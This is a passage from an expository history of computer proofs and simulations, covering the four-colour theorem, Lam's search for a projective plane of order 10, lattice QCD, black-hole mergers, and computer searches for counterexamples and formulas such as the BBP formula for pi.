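Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking 700 pages of the work and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. Haken was reassured by how easy the repairs were, because if one configuration failed, others could replace it. In the 1980s, rumours of a serious flaw spread. They probably began with a mistake that a German student, Ulrich Schmidt, had noticed and Haken took two weeks to correct.

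In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) say they tried to read the original proof but soon gave up. They were less worried about the computer than about the part done by hand, which as far as they knew no one had completely checked. They spent a year producing their own proof by the same general method, using a computer for both parts. Testing reducibility took about three hours on a workstation, and checking that the set of configurations was unavoidable took twenty minutes. A student of one of the paper's referees wrote separate programs and got the same results.

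Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) gave another proof, which uses only the simplest kind of reducibility, where Kempe's swaps are enough whatever colours the ring starts with. Earlier proofs also used configurations that work only if one first merges some dots to limit the possible colourings.

| Proof | Configurations | Discharging rules | Largest ring |
|---|---|---|---|
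| Appel and Haken | 1,482 | 487 | 14 |
| Robertson and colleagues | 633 | 32 | 14 |
| Steinberger | 2,822 | 42 | 16 |

In September 2004 the French computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, based on the version with 633 configurations. The proof assistant Coq checked its roughly 60,000 lines, which covered both the reasoning and the calculations. Readers no longer had to trust a program written for this theorem, but they still had to trust Coq, which mathematicians and computer scientists also use for other proofs. They also had to check that Gonthier had stated the theorem correctly.

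### Lam's search for a projective plane

Another famous computer proof of the period showed that something does not exist. Lam, Thiel and Swiercz (1989), in *The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10*, define a projective plane of order n as a set of n² + n + 1 points and equally many lines. Each line contains n + 1 points, any two lines meet at exactly one point, and any two points lie on exactly one line. For n = 2 we can number the points from 1 to 7 and take these lines:

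124, 235, 346, 457, 561, 672, 713

Any two of them share exactly one number. Planes exist whenever n is a prime or a power of a prime, and theory rules out n = 6. The first case that theory could not settle was n = 10.

A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines, so it can be written as a table of zeros and ones with 111 rows and 111 columns. There are far too many such tables to try, but mathematicians had proved that the table would have to contain at least one of three patterns. Computer searches had ruled out two of them by 1986. The third pattern involves 19 points and allows 66 top left-hand corners for the table. Lam and colleagues eliminated 21 of these by argument. They found about 640,000 ways to extend the other 45 a little further, and their programs tried to continue from each one without success. This took about 27 months on a VAX minicomputer and three months on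 a Cray supercomputer. When the main run ended in November 1988, the group found that two of the 640,000 cases had been too big for the Cray program's storage, and finished those separately.

The computer search for a finite projective plane of order 10 found none, which left very little to check. In *Is This Really the End?*, a chapter of *The Search for a Finite Projective Plane of Order 10*, Lam called this "only an experimental result" that badly needed independent verification. The Cray's memory changed a digit at random about once every thousand hours, so Lam expected two or three undetected errors, and the group found one by chance.

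Lam argued that these errors were very unlikely to matter. A plane of order 10 would contain 24,675 copies of the third pattern, and each copy would lead to one of the 640,000 starting points. Even if they all led to the same one, the chance that any of three random errors had affected it would be about 1 in 200,000. This argument covers random hardware faults but not programming mistakes, which could affect thousands of cases in the same way.

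An independent search in 2011 also found no plane. Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, then translated the problem into true-or-false conditions for SAT solvers, general programs that decide whether such conditions can all hold at once. The solvers also produced certificates, step-by-step records that a separate program can check. For the third pattern, the certificates filled about 120 terabytes, and checking them took about twice as much computing as the search. In the group's earlier paper, *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020), the certificates for one of the other patterns filled about one terabyte.

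The recheck confirmed that there is no plane, but for eight of the 45 corners, Bright and colleagues counted a different number of starting points from Lam's group. In seven of these, the older list was longer, which might only mean that it contained duplicates. In the eighth, the older list had 5,958 entries and the new one had 8,040, so the original search may have missed about 2,000 starting points. The total from the 2011 search matched neither. Nobody can find out why the counts differ, because the old code and data no longer exist. The new result is not a formal proof either, since it relies on theory and some scripts that no proof assistant has checked.

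### Tymoczko, his critics and Thurston

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem had brought experiment into mathematics. A traditional proof convinces people, can be written out in formal logic, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it. Nobody can go through Appel and Haken's reducibility tests. We accept the results because we trust that the computer and its program worked properly, much as an astronomer trusts a telescope. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has to change their idea of what a proof is.

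Several people replied in 1980. Paul Teller argued that surveying is how we find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one, so using a computer changes only how we check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that hand calculations also depend on trusting that the person calculating has made no mistakes. Ted Swart, who had been close to proving the theorem, added that computers, unlike people, don't get tired or lose concentration.

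The history supports Tymoczko's critics on reliability. Delaunay's theory of the Moon contained mistakes for a century, and Robertson's group had more doubts about Appel and Haken's work by hand than about their programs. Yet Tymoczko's account fits Lam's search well. As Lam said, the best evidence for the original result was that the machines had probably worked and that a plane would have been hard to miss. Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem left much less to take on trust. The two cases suggest that computer proofs deserve widely different degrees of confidence, depending largely on whether other people can repeat and check them.

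Mathematicians objected to more than the proof's reliability. When Haken explained it at a meeting in Toronto in August 1976, one observer expected a great ovation but heard polite applause. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the proof did not explain why the theorem is true, and that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence." William Thurston, a geometer who had won the Fields Medal, gave the best-known account of this reaction in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why it was true, which the computer proof did not explain.

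Gonthier's proof should have satisfied almost anyone who doubted the theorem, but mathematicians kept looking for a better explanation, which fits Thurston's view. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) uses the theorem as a leading example of a solved problem that still leaves people dissatisfied.

Thurston's essay also shows that this problem can arise without a computer. In the 1970s Thurston proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon left the subject. Thurston blamed this partly on having published results without passing on the way of thinking behind them.

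### Effects on graph theory

After 1976 one head of department would not let Appel and Haken meet the graduate students, on the grounds that no first-rate mathematician would now look for a proper proof, because it would not be the first. Graph theorists, who study networks of dots and lines, kept working on the problem, however, and some used the theorem to prove other theorems.

Hadwiger's conjecture extends the four-colour theorem to networks that need not lie flat. Under the conjecture, k − 1 colours are enough for any network that cannot be shrunk to k dots, all joined to one another, by deleting parts and merging neighbouring dots. The case k = 5 is equivalent to the four-colour theorem. In 1993 Robertson, Seymour and Thomas proved the case k = 6 by showing that it follows from the four-colour theorem, so their result also depends on a computer. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*,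 Thomas describes other statements equivalent to the theorem, and Wilson notes that some concern subjects as distant as the divisibility of whole numbers. Discharging also became a standard method for other colouring problems.

The proofs also give a method for colouring a map, which is to find a reducible configuration, remove it, colour the rest, and put it back using Kempe's swaps. With Appel and Haken's version, the time grows as n⁴ for a map of n countries. Robertson's group reduced this to n². Wilson calculates that at a million steps a second, a map of 1,000 countries would take more than eleven days by the first method and one second by the second.

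Nobody improved on n² for almost thirty years. The older proofs guarantee only one configuration at a time, and putting it back can mean recolouring much of the map. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of well-separated places where a large map can be simplified grows in proportion to the map's size. An algorithm can therefore remove a fixed share of the map at once, and the time grows only as n log n. In October 2026 the same group's *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* reduced this to n, which no method can improve on because it has to colour every country. These results describe how the time grows on very large maps. The method may not be fast on an ordinary map, because the theory guarantees only that each round of swaps brings at least one in 786,432 of the unfinished configurations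 closer to a colouring.

The 2026 proof uses 8,202 configurations, more than any earlier proof. A program sorted over 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods into few enough groups to check in a couple of hours on 256 processor cores. But people can understand one of the proof's findings, that reducible configurations turn up even in "flat" parts of a map, where every dot has a charge of zero after discharging. Inoue and colleagues expect this finding to help with maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut.

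No one has yet found a short proof. Moore's map shows that the usual method cannot avoid large rings, so a proof by hand would probably need a new idea. In *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory*, Baldridge and McCarty (2024) borrow ideas from gauge theory, the field 't Hooft and Veltman worked on, and hope to explain why the 633 configurations are reducible. The paper proves reducibility for the smallest interesting one, the diamond, which Birkhoff proved reducible by hand in 1913.

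## 1979–2025: simulating quarks and colliding black holes

Physicists can often use a number that is a few per cent off, provided they know how far off it might be, whereas a proof of the four-colour theorem fails if one case is wrong. By the mid-1970s, physicists had two theories whose equations fit in a few lines but which they could not solve where they most wanted answers. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) describes how quarks and gluons form particles such as the proton, and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, describes what happens when two black holes collide. Numerical simulation took about thirty years to give answers for the proton and forty for the black holes.

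### Quarks on a grid

At high energies the force between quarks is weak, so each extra loop in a Feynman diagram adds a smaller correction. Inside a proton the force is strong and the corrections stop shrinking, which left physicists unable to explain the mass of ordinary matter. Dürr, Fodor and colleagues (2009), in *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*, note that protons and neutrons make up over 99% of that mass, and that about 95% of their mass comes from the energy of the quarks and gluons inside them.

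In 1974 Kenneth Wilson proposed replacing continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid, or lattice. A lattice calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Put the quark fields on the points of the grid, and a three-by-three table of numbers for the gluon field on each link between neighbouring points.
2. Give every possible arrangement of the fields a weight e^(−S), where S, the action, is a number calculated from the arrangement. The weights are positive because the calculation treats time as a fourth direction of space.
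3. Sample arrangements by the Monte Carlo method. The rule that Metropolis and colleagues used for fluids works here too, with S in place of the energy divided by kT.
4. Average the quantity of interest over the sample.
5. Repeat on finer grids and work out where the answers are heading as the spacing shrinks to zero.

To find a particle's mass M, physicists calculate how strongly the fields at one time are correlated with those a time t later. This correlation, C(t), eventually falls as e^(−Mt), so it falls faster for heavier particles. With a grid spacing a,

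M = (0.1973/a) · ln[C(t)/C(t + a)]

Here a is in femtometres (a proton is a little under two femtometres across), and M is in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), the unit physicists use for particle masses. If the correlation shrinks by a factor of 1.5 at each step of 0.085 femtometres, M is 0.94 GeV, about the mass of a proton.

The first simulations left out the quarks. *Kenneth Wilson and lattice QCD* (2015) describes how Michael Creutz, Laurence Jacobs and Claudio Rebbi in 1979 simulated a very simple gauge theory, in which each link between grid points holds one of two values, and found an abrupt change of state, similar to freezing. Creutz then simulated a Yang–Mills theory with two kinds of charge instead of QCD's three, on grids of up to 10,000 points, and calculated the string tension σ. When two charges are far apart, the energy between them grows as σ times the distance, so no finite energy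 can separate them completely. This would explain why nobody has ever seen a quark on its own.

As Creutz made the grid finer, the force at the scale of one link grew weaker, at the rate that diagrams predict for short distances. A single theory therefore seemed to give both a weak force at close range and an unbreakable bond at long range, a combination nobody had been able to derive from the equations. Wilson reported Monte Carlo work on the same theory in a 1979 lecture, so someone else would probably have found this soon if Creutz had not.

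### The mass of the proton

Including quarks takes far more computing, because pairs of quarks and antiquarks constantly appear and vanish, and their effect on the weight depends on every link in the grid at once. Many physicists ignored these pairs. Dürr and colleagues say that a thorough calculation of the particle masses without them took almost twenty years and agreed with experiment to within about 10%. More computing would not have removed this disagreement, since it came from leaving out the pairs.

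A collaboration named after Budapest, Marseille and Wuppertal (BMW) included them in a calculation published in 2008. It also had to control three other sources of error:

- **Spacing.** The group used grids with spacings of about 0.125, 0.085 and 0.065 femtometres and extrapolated to zero.
- **Volume.** A particle in a small box is affected by its own copies on the other side of the boundary. The group used boxes up to about four femtometres wide.
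- **Quark masses.** Light quarks cost the most to simulate. The group used quarks heavier than the real ones, which gave the pion, the lightest particle made of quarks, a mass of 0.19 GeV or more instead of 0.135. It then extrapolated to the real value.

QCD predicts only the ratios of masses, so the group took the measured masses of the pion, the kaon and the Ξ as inputs and predicted the others.

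| Particle | Measured mass (GeV) | Calculated mass (GeV) |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.775 | 0.775 ± 0.032 |
| Proton and neutron (average) | 0.939 | 0.936 ± 0.033 |
| Λ | 1.116 | 1.114 ± 0.016 |
| Σ | 1.191 | 1.169 ± 0.023 |
| Δ | 1.232 | 1.248 ± 0.115 |
| Ω | 1.672 | 1.676 ± 0.025 |

The uncertainty for the proton is about 3.5%. Experimenters already knew all these masses far more precisely, but the results gave physicists good evidence that QCD is correct at low energies, where they had hardly been able to test it. Lattice calculations also supply numbers that experimenters cannot measure directly. *Lattice QCD at the physical point* (Durr, Fodor, Hoelbling and colleagues, 2010) reports the masses of the light quarks to better than 2%. CERN Courier's *How strong is the strong interaction?* (2026) reports a calculation of the strength of the force to half a per cent. All of this work needed computers,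 since no one could have done the sampling by hand.

### The muon's magnetic moment

Lattice calculations have also removed the evidence for an apparent discovery. Physicists compare the muon's measured value of (g − 2)/2 with theory, as they do for the electron. Undiscovered heavy particles would typically affect the muon's value about 43,000 times as much as the electron's.

The prediction is uncertain mainly because a photon near the muon can briefly turn into quarks and antiquarks, an effect called hadronic vacuum polarization. For a long time physicists estimated this effect by measuring how often colliding electrons and positrons produce particles made of quarks, which shows how strongly photons are linked to quarks (Quanta Magazine, *Physicists Solve a Big Quantum Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up*). Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues (2020) based the physics community's agreed prediction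 on such data in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*.

In April 2021 Fermilab, near Chicago, published its first measurement, which agreed with an earlier one from Brookhaven National Laboratory. The combined result exceeded the prediction by 4.2 standard deviations, close to the five that particle physicists require for a discovery. On the same day the BMW group published a lattice calculation of the quark effect that brought the prediction much closer to the measurement. Two other collaborations later obtained similar results. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) replaced the value from collider data with an average of lattice results.

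| (g − 2)/2 for the muon, in units of 10⁻¹¹ | 2020–21 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main quark effect | 6,931 ± 40 (collider data) | 7,132 ± 61 (lattice) |
| Total prediction | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 116,592,033 ± 62 |
| Average measurement | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 |
| Measurement minus prediction | 251 ± 59 | 38 ± 63 |

The last measurement includes Fermilab's final result, which is accurate to 127 parts per billion. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes that result in full. The measured value hardly changed between 2021 and 2025, but the prediction rose by 223 units, about 200 of which came from the switch to lattice results. The new prediction is less precise than the old one, but the gap would have closed without that loss of precision, because a difference of 38 units is less than one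 standard deviation even with the old uncertainty.

Researchers who know the measured value may stop looking for errors once their answer matches it. To avoid this in its next calculation, the BMW group multiplied its data by unknown random numbers and removed them only when the analysis was final. In *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) report a prediction within half a standard deviation of the measurement. This version combines lattice results with collider data at low energies, where the experiments agree.

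They disagree at higher energies. In 2023 the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk found a rate of pion production that fits the lattice results but not most earlier experiments, including CMD-3's own predecessor. Experts questioned the team at length and found no mistake. Aliberti and colleagues decided they could not sensibly average the collider data. *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 4.6 standard deviations between the lattice and the older data for a smaller quark effect. The older experiments probably have an overlooked source of error, but until physicists find it, the case for the new prediction rests on the agreement among lattice groups.

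### Why black-hole programs crashed

General relativity gives an exact formula for a single black hole but none for two that orbit each other. While the two are far apart, physicists can approximate their motion by adding corrections to Newton's law. After they merge, physicists can treat the new black hole as a single one with small disturbances that die away. Neither approximation is reliable for the collision itself.

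To simulate a black hole collision, a program divides spacetime into slices, each representing all of space at one moment. It uses some of Einstein's equations to compute each slice from the one before. The rest, called constraints, must hold on every slice. An exact solution that satisfies the constraints at the start will always satisfy them, but a computed solution always has small errors.

Susan Hahn and Richard Lindquist made the first attempt to simulate colliding black holes in 1964, but had to stop after a few dozen steps because the errors had grown too large. In the mid-1970s Larry Smarr simulated head-on collisions, whose symmetry removes one dimension from the problem. Programs for orbiting black holes kept crashing for another thirty years, usually before the holes had completed one orbit. One cause was that curvature becomes infinite inside a black hole, and no computer can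 store an infinite number. The grid could also stretch or fall into a hole, because general relativity lets the programmer choose any coordinates and most choices make the simulation fail.

The constraints caused the most persistent trouble. In the usual form of the equations, a small violation could grow exponentially. If it starts at one part in a million and doubles with each unit of time, it is as large as the solution after twenty units. A finer grid helps very little. In a typical program, halving the spacing makes the starting error four times smaller, which delays the crash by two units. But it takes sixteen times as much computing, because there are twice as many points in each of three directions and twice as many time steps. Delaying the crash by ten units would take about a million times as much.

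Frans Pretorius solved these problems in 2005 with a combination of changes:

- He wrote the equations in *generalized harmonic coordinates*, in which each part of the gravitational field obeys something close to an ordinary wave equation. Programmers already knew how to solve wave equations stably.
- He added terms that are zero for an exact solution but make any violation of the constraints die away. If C is the size of the violation, the equation C′ = kC, which makes it grow, becomes C′ = −κC, which makes it shrink.
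- He cut the inside of each black hole out of the grid. Nothing inside can affect the outside, so this does not change the answer there.

In *Evolution of Binary Black Hole Spacetimes*, Pretorius described two equal black holes going through a single plunging orbit, merging and settling down. The final black hole was spinning at about 70% of the maximum rate.

Later that year two groups, led by Manuela Campanelli in Texas and Joan Centrella at NASA, independently succeeded using a different form of the equations and keeping the insides of the black holes on the grid. Earlier programs of this type had held each hole at a fixed grid position, which twisted the coordinates as the holes orbited, but the two groups let the holes move. *Matters of Gravity* (2006), a newsletter for specialists, counted four groups that had made significant progress since Pretorius. The methods differed so much that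 they were good checks on one another. Marronetti and Tichy (2011), in *Recent Advances in the Numerical Simulations of Binary Black Holes*, wrote that the problem had moved from "really-hard-problems" to "things-we-know-how-to-do".

### The first gravitational waves

On 14 September 2015 the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded gravitational waves, faint ripples in spacetime, from two merging black holes. A program that looks for any similar burst in both detectors flagged the signal within three minutes. It used no simulated waveforms, so LIGO could have found the waves without simulations, although popular accounts sometimes suggest otherwise. According to the program's analysis, noise would produce such a signal less than once in 22,500 years.

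A second search compared the data with about 250,000 predicted waveforms, which physicists had calculated from formulas, some of them adjusted to match simulations. This search lowered the false-alarm rate to less than once in 203,000 years. The difference hardly mattered for such a strong signal, but many later signals were too weak for the simpler search.

Physicists could also work out by hand roughly what had collided. As two objects spiral together, the frequency f of their waves rises at a rate f′, and while they are still well separated the two quantities give a combination of the masses called the chirp mass:

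𝓜 = (c³/G) · [(5/96) · π^(−8/3) · f^(−11/3) · f′]^(3/5)

For this signal 𝓜 was about 30 times the Sun's mass, so the two objects together had at least about 70 times the Sun's mass, before a correction for the expansion of the universe. Near the end they were circling each other 75 times a second, so they were only about 350 kilometres apart. No known objects except black holes are both that heavy and that small.

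Physicists needed the simulations for the collision itself. By comparing the signal with waveforms based on them, they found that black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses had merged into one of 62, and that gravitational waves had carried away the other three solar masses as energy. They could also check that general relativity holds where gravity is strong and changing fast. Before 2005 they had only approximations of the collision. In 2000 Alessandra Buonanno and Thibault Damour had estimated the whole waveform with pen and paper and some simple numerical work. They got its shape about right, but their estimate of the final black hole's spin was roughly 0.8 instead of 0.7. Without simulations LIGO would still have made its discovery, but physicists could not have interpreted a small mismatch with theory.

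### Black holes that leave their galaxies

Gravitational waves carry momentum, so a merged black hole recoils if the merger emits more of them in one direction. Physicists had known this for decades and mostly expected speeds of up to a few hundred kilometres a second. Early simulations of black holes without spin gave recoils of at most about 175 kilometres a second. In 2007 several groups simulated black holes spinning in opposite directions in the plane of their orbit and found recoils of thousands of kilometres a second, with a maximum near 4,000, which is fast enough to escape any known galaxy.

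Astronomers had not expected this, and it affected their account of how giant black holes grow, which assumes that most of them stay in their galaxies and keep merging. Physicists could later trace much of the effect to a known approximate formula for spinning bodies, which suggests that someone could have suspected it by hand. As with the vibrating string in 1953, people used a computer to find something they already had the means to notice but had not looked for.

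### Faster machines and better methods

The change in method was more clearly decisive for black holes than for quarks, because the groups that failed in the early 2000s had much the same computers as the groups that succeeded in 2005. But the new method would not have been enough in 1964, because the IBM 7090 of that period could hold only 32,768 numbers in its memory. That is one number for each point of a 32 × 32 × 32 grid, and solving Einstein's equations takes dozens at each point.

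Better algorithms and faster computers both mattered for simulating quarks throughout this period. In 2001 Akira Ukawa estimated from recent experience that halving the pion's mass in a simulation would require about 64 times as much computation, so simulations with realistic quark masses seemed years away. By 2006 new algorithms had reduced this factor to about four. The world's fastest supercomputer in 2008 was also about 150 times as fast as the one in 2001.

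The muon calculation needed further changes of both kinds. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) reports that the uncertainty in lattice results for the quark effect fell from 5–10% to less than 1% in about ten years. Stokes and colleagues report that their 2020 result was 3.4 times as precise as their previous one. Reducing the Monte Carlo error that much by sampling alone would have taken about twelve times as much computing, and it would not have reduced the largest error, which came from the size of the box. The group widened the box from six femtometres to eleven, improved the sampling method and calculated several small effects that it had previously left out. Its latest and finest grid has about 400 million points, 40,000 times as many as Creutz's largest. The group needed a powerful computer to use such a grid, but it also had to decide which error to reduce next.

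### Does a simulation give new knowledge?

The philosophers Claus Beisbart and John Norton defended a version of the objection that a simulation only works out what the theory already contained. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* (2012), they argued that a simulation is a long chain of reasoning from assumptions, even when it uses random numbers, and cannot observe the world as an experiment does. But the philosopher Paul Humphreys had argued in 2009 that simulation raises new questions about knowledge, because no person can follow all the steps.

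Beisbart and Norton are right that the information in a simulation comes from its assumptions. If general relativity were wrong about colliding black holes, even a correct simulation of it would give wrong results, and only a detector could reveal the error. But a theorem also follows from assumptions that people already had, and mathematicians still learn something by proving it. Physicists likewise had the equations of QCD for 35 years without knowing whether they gave the right mass for the proton, and Einstein's equations for 90 years without knowing that a merged black hole could leave its galaxy.

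Simulation is also less automatic than the objection implies. Physicists must choose how large a box to use and how to extrapolate to zero spacing, and a poor choice gives a wrong answer that may look reasonable. They therefore trusted the lattice value for the muon much more after separate groups reproduced it using different methods. But lattice calculations can show only what the known particles should do. If an unknown particle is distorting the collider results, physicists will have to find it by experiment.

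## 1985–2016: computer searches for formulas, counterexamples and proofs

Mathematicians have also used computers to search for things that may not exist, such as a formula for a constant, a number that disproves a conjecture, or a proof, whereas a physicist who simulates a proton knows that it has a mass to calculate.

### Numbers that break a rule

In 1919 George Pólya sorted the whole numbers into two groups, those with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number, counting repeats. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 has two factors, so it belongs to the even group, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so it belongs to the odd group. Pólya checked up to about 1,500 and found that, from 2 onwards, the even group never outnumbered the odd group. If this pattern held for all larger numbers, it would imply the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about where the zeta function equals zero.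 The hypothesis limits how irregularly prime numbers can occur.

Brian Haselgrove showed in 1958 that the even group does sometimes lead. Albert Ingham had found that the difference between the groups behaves like a sum of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function. If a suitably weighted sum of some of these waves is positive at even one place, the even group must lead infinitely often. Borwein, Ferguson and Mossinghoff report in *Sign Changes in Sums of the Liouville Function* that Haselgrove used 649 zeros and found a place where the weighted sum was 0.00495. That place corresponds to numbers with about 360 digits.

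Haselgrove ran the calculation on EDSAC 1 in Cambridge and repeated it on a computer in Manchester before publishing, according to MacTutor's *Colin Brian Haselgrove*. The biography also says that he found a counterexample, but he disproved the conjecture without identifying a particular number. R. S. Lehman found a counterexample in 1960, and in 1980 Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257. A person who took ten seconds to classify each number, working 40 hours a week, would need more than 1,200 years to reach it. Haselgrove also disproved a related conjecture, whose first exception is 72,185,376,951,205. Borwein and colleagues found it using about two and a half years of processor time over thirty nights on a cluster of computers.

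Other counterexamples are easy to write down. Leonhard Euler had conjectured in 1769 that it takes at least three cubes to add up to a cube, four fourth powers to add up to a fourth power, and so on. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, disproved this in two sentences, with an equation they had found on a CDC 6600:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

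In *Four Fifths = A Fifth*, Hayes (2014) repeated the search on a laptop in about thirty seconds. There are about 18 million ways to choose four numbers below 144, so a person spending ten seconds on each could have tried them all in 25 years. Checking remainders would have shortened the work, because a fifth power always leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 10 when divided by 11. The computer therefore made the search faster, although nobody starting by hand could have known that it would end at 144.

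Fourth powers needed more theory. In 1986 Noam Elkies used an elliptic curve to find

2,682,440⁴ + 15,365,639⁴ + 18,796,760⁴ = 20,615,673⁴

Trying combinations of numbers this large one by one would have been hopeless.

Some mathematicians thought little of such results. Hayes came across a 1970 paper on computers in mathematics that dismissed Lander and Parkin's result as contributing nothing to the subject's concepts, and misprinted their equation with 85 instead of 84. Math Scholar's *Computation, AI and the future of mathematics* describes a similar disdain for computing among senior mathematicians at Stanford in the 1970s. But a counterexample at least stops people from trying to prove something false.

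### The Mertens conjecture

Franz Mertens studied a count like Pólya's, but left out every number divisible by a square larger than 1. Let M(x) be how many of the remaining numbers up to x have an even number of prime factors, minus how many have an odd number. In 1897 Mertens published a 50-page table of M(x) for x up to 10,000 and concluded that M(x) very probably stays between −√x and √x for every x above 1. That bound would also have implied the Riemann hypothesis.

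Later tables seemed to support Mertens. From values of M(x) for x up to five million, Robert von Sterneck made the stronger conjecture that M(x) stays between −½√x and ½√x once x passes 200. This first fails on the positive side at x = 7,725,030,629, but no value calculated by the early 1980s exceeded 0.6√x in absolute value.

Odlyzko and te Riele, in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*, published in 1985, used Ingham's idea. If y is the natural logarithm of x, then M(x)/√x behaves roughly like

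A₁ cos(γ₁y − ψ₁) + A₂ cos(γ₂y − ψ₂) + …

Each wave comes from one zero of the zeta function, which fixes its height A, its frequency γ and its starting point ψ. If the 70 highest of the first 400 waves all peaked together, they would add up to about 1.08, so the total could pass 1 at a value of y where they nearly do. If the waves' timing is effectively random, the first such y should be around 10⁷⁰, far too large to find by trying values in turn.

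Odlyzko and te Riele found one with an algorithm that Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász had recently published. The algorithm works on a lattice, the set of points you can reach by adding whole-number multiples of a few given arrows, and quickly finds unusually short combinations of those arrows. Odlyzko and te Riele chose the arrows so that a short enough combination would reveal a y at which the chosen waves nearly peak. The algorithm found a good enough y, although it wasn't guaranteed to.

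They then calculated a weighted sum over the first 2,000 zeros, which they had computed to more than 100 digits. The sum exceeded 1.06 at one point and fell below −1.009 at another. Ingham's theorem therefore implies that M(x) rises above √x and falls below −√x infinitely often. The argument doesn't identify any such x, and they suspected that there is none below 10²⁰, or perhaps even 10³⁰.

Computing the zeros took about 40 hours on one computer, and the lattice calculations took about 10 hours on a Cray-1. Te Riele had earlier spent several hundred hours with an older method, reached only 0.860, and concluded that a disproof was unlikely with the technology of the day. Odlyzko and te Riele credit their success to the new algorithm, not faster computers. In *Some Historical and other Notes about the Mertens Conjecture*, te Riele (1985) complains that newspapers paid too little attention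 to the algorithm. The disproof still required a computer, because nobody could have done lattice calculations with such long numbers by hand.

### A formula for pi

Similar methods can find formulas. An integer relation among some numbers is a way to multiply them by integers, not all zero, so that the results add up to zero. For two numbers, Euclid's method of repeated subtraction finds such a relation. Take a = 0.75 and b = 1.25. Then b − a = 0.5, a − 0.5 = 0.25, and 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0. Working back through these steps gives 3b − 5a = 0.

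*Integer Relation Detection* (Bailey, 2000) describes PSLQ, an algorithm by Helaman Ferguson that does something similar for longer lists. It repeatedly subtracts multiples of the numbers from one another and records the multiples, until one entry is zero to within the computer's working precision. Finding a relation among n numbers with multipliers of up to d digits requires at least n × d digits of precision. Extra digits make a coincidental match less likely. With ten numbers and two-digit multipliers, there are about 10²³ combinations, so it is extremely unlikely that any of them would match zero to 100 digits by chance.

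In 1995 Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe, at Simon Fraser University in Canada, noticed that a well-known series for the logarithm of 2 gives its binary digits from any starting point, without the earlier ones. Plouffe then searched for a series of the same kind for π and found

π = Σ (1/16ⁱ) · [4/(8i + 1) − 2/(8i + 4) − 1/(8i + 5) − 1/(8i + 6)]

where i runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first three totals are 3.1333, 3.1414 and 3.1416.

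A simpler number, 1/7, shows how to find a digit without computing the ones before it. Multiplying 1/7 by 10¹⁰⁰ moves the decimal point to just before the 101st decimal digit. Only the fractional part now matters, so we just need the remainder when 10¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7. Repeated squaring shows that it is 4, and 4/7 = 0.571…, so the digit is 5. Plouffe's formula contains powers of 16, so the same method, applied one term at a time, gives digits of π in base 16. In 2000 Colin Percival used 1,734 computers in 56 countries to find that the quadrillionth binary digit of π is 0 (Bailey, 2006, *The BBP Algorithm for Pi*).

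The search gave the formula but no proof. Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe (1996), in *On the Rapid Computation of Various Polylogarithmic Constants*, proved it by turning each part of the series into an integral and combining them:

π = ∫₀¹ (16y − 16)/(y⁴ − 2y³ + 4y − 4) dy

A student can work this out with ordinary calculus. The three write that their proof "entirely conceals the route to discovery", which combined inspired guessing with long PSLQ searches. They also looked for a similar formula for decimal digits, but found none with multipliers up to about a trillion.

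In *The story behind a formula for Pi*, Plouffe (2003) disputes this account, saying that another program, PARI-GP, found the formula. Plouffe also regrets sharing the credit with Borwein and Bailey. Both programs search for integer relations, so the disagreement is more about credit than about what the computer contributed.

The computer search probably only sped up the formula's discovery. Each series of this type equals a combination of logarithms, arctangents and multiples of π, so an eighteenth-century mathematician could have looked for a way to combine such series so that everything but π cancels. Plouffe had wanted a way to compute distant digits of π since 1974, but few others had a reason to look for one because mathematicians generally assumed that no shortcut existed.

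PSLQ also found relations that no one could have found by hand. When the formula x → rx(1 − x) is applied repeatedly, the values of x settle into cycles that repeatedly double in length as r increases, before becoming chaotic. One of these doublings occurs at r = 3.5644…. David Broadhurst used PSLQ to find that a number closely related to this value appears to satisfy an equation of degree 120. The calculation needed 10,000-digit arithmetic. The equation's coefficients fall steadily from 257³⁰ to 1, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the equation were false.

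### Identities without ingenuity

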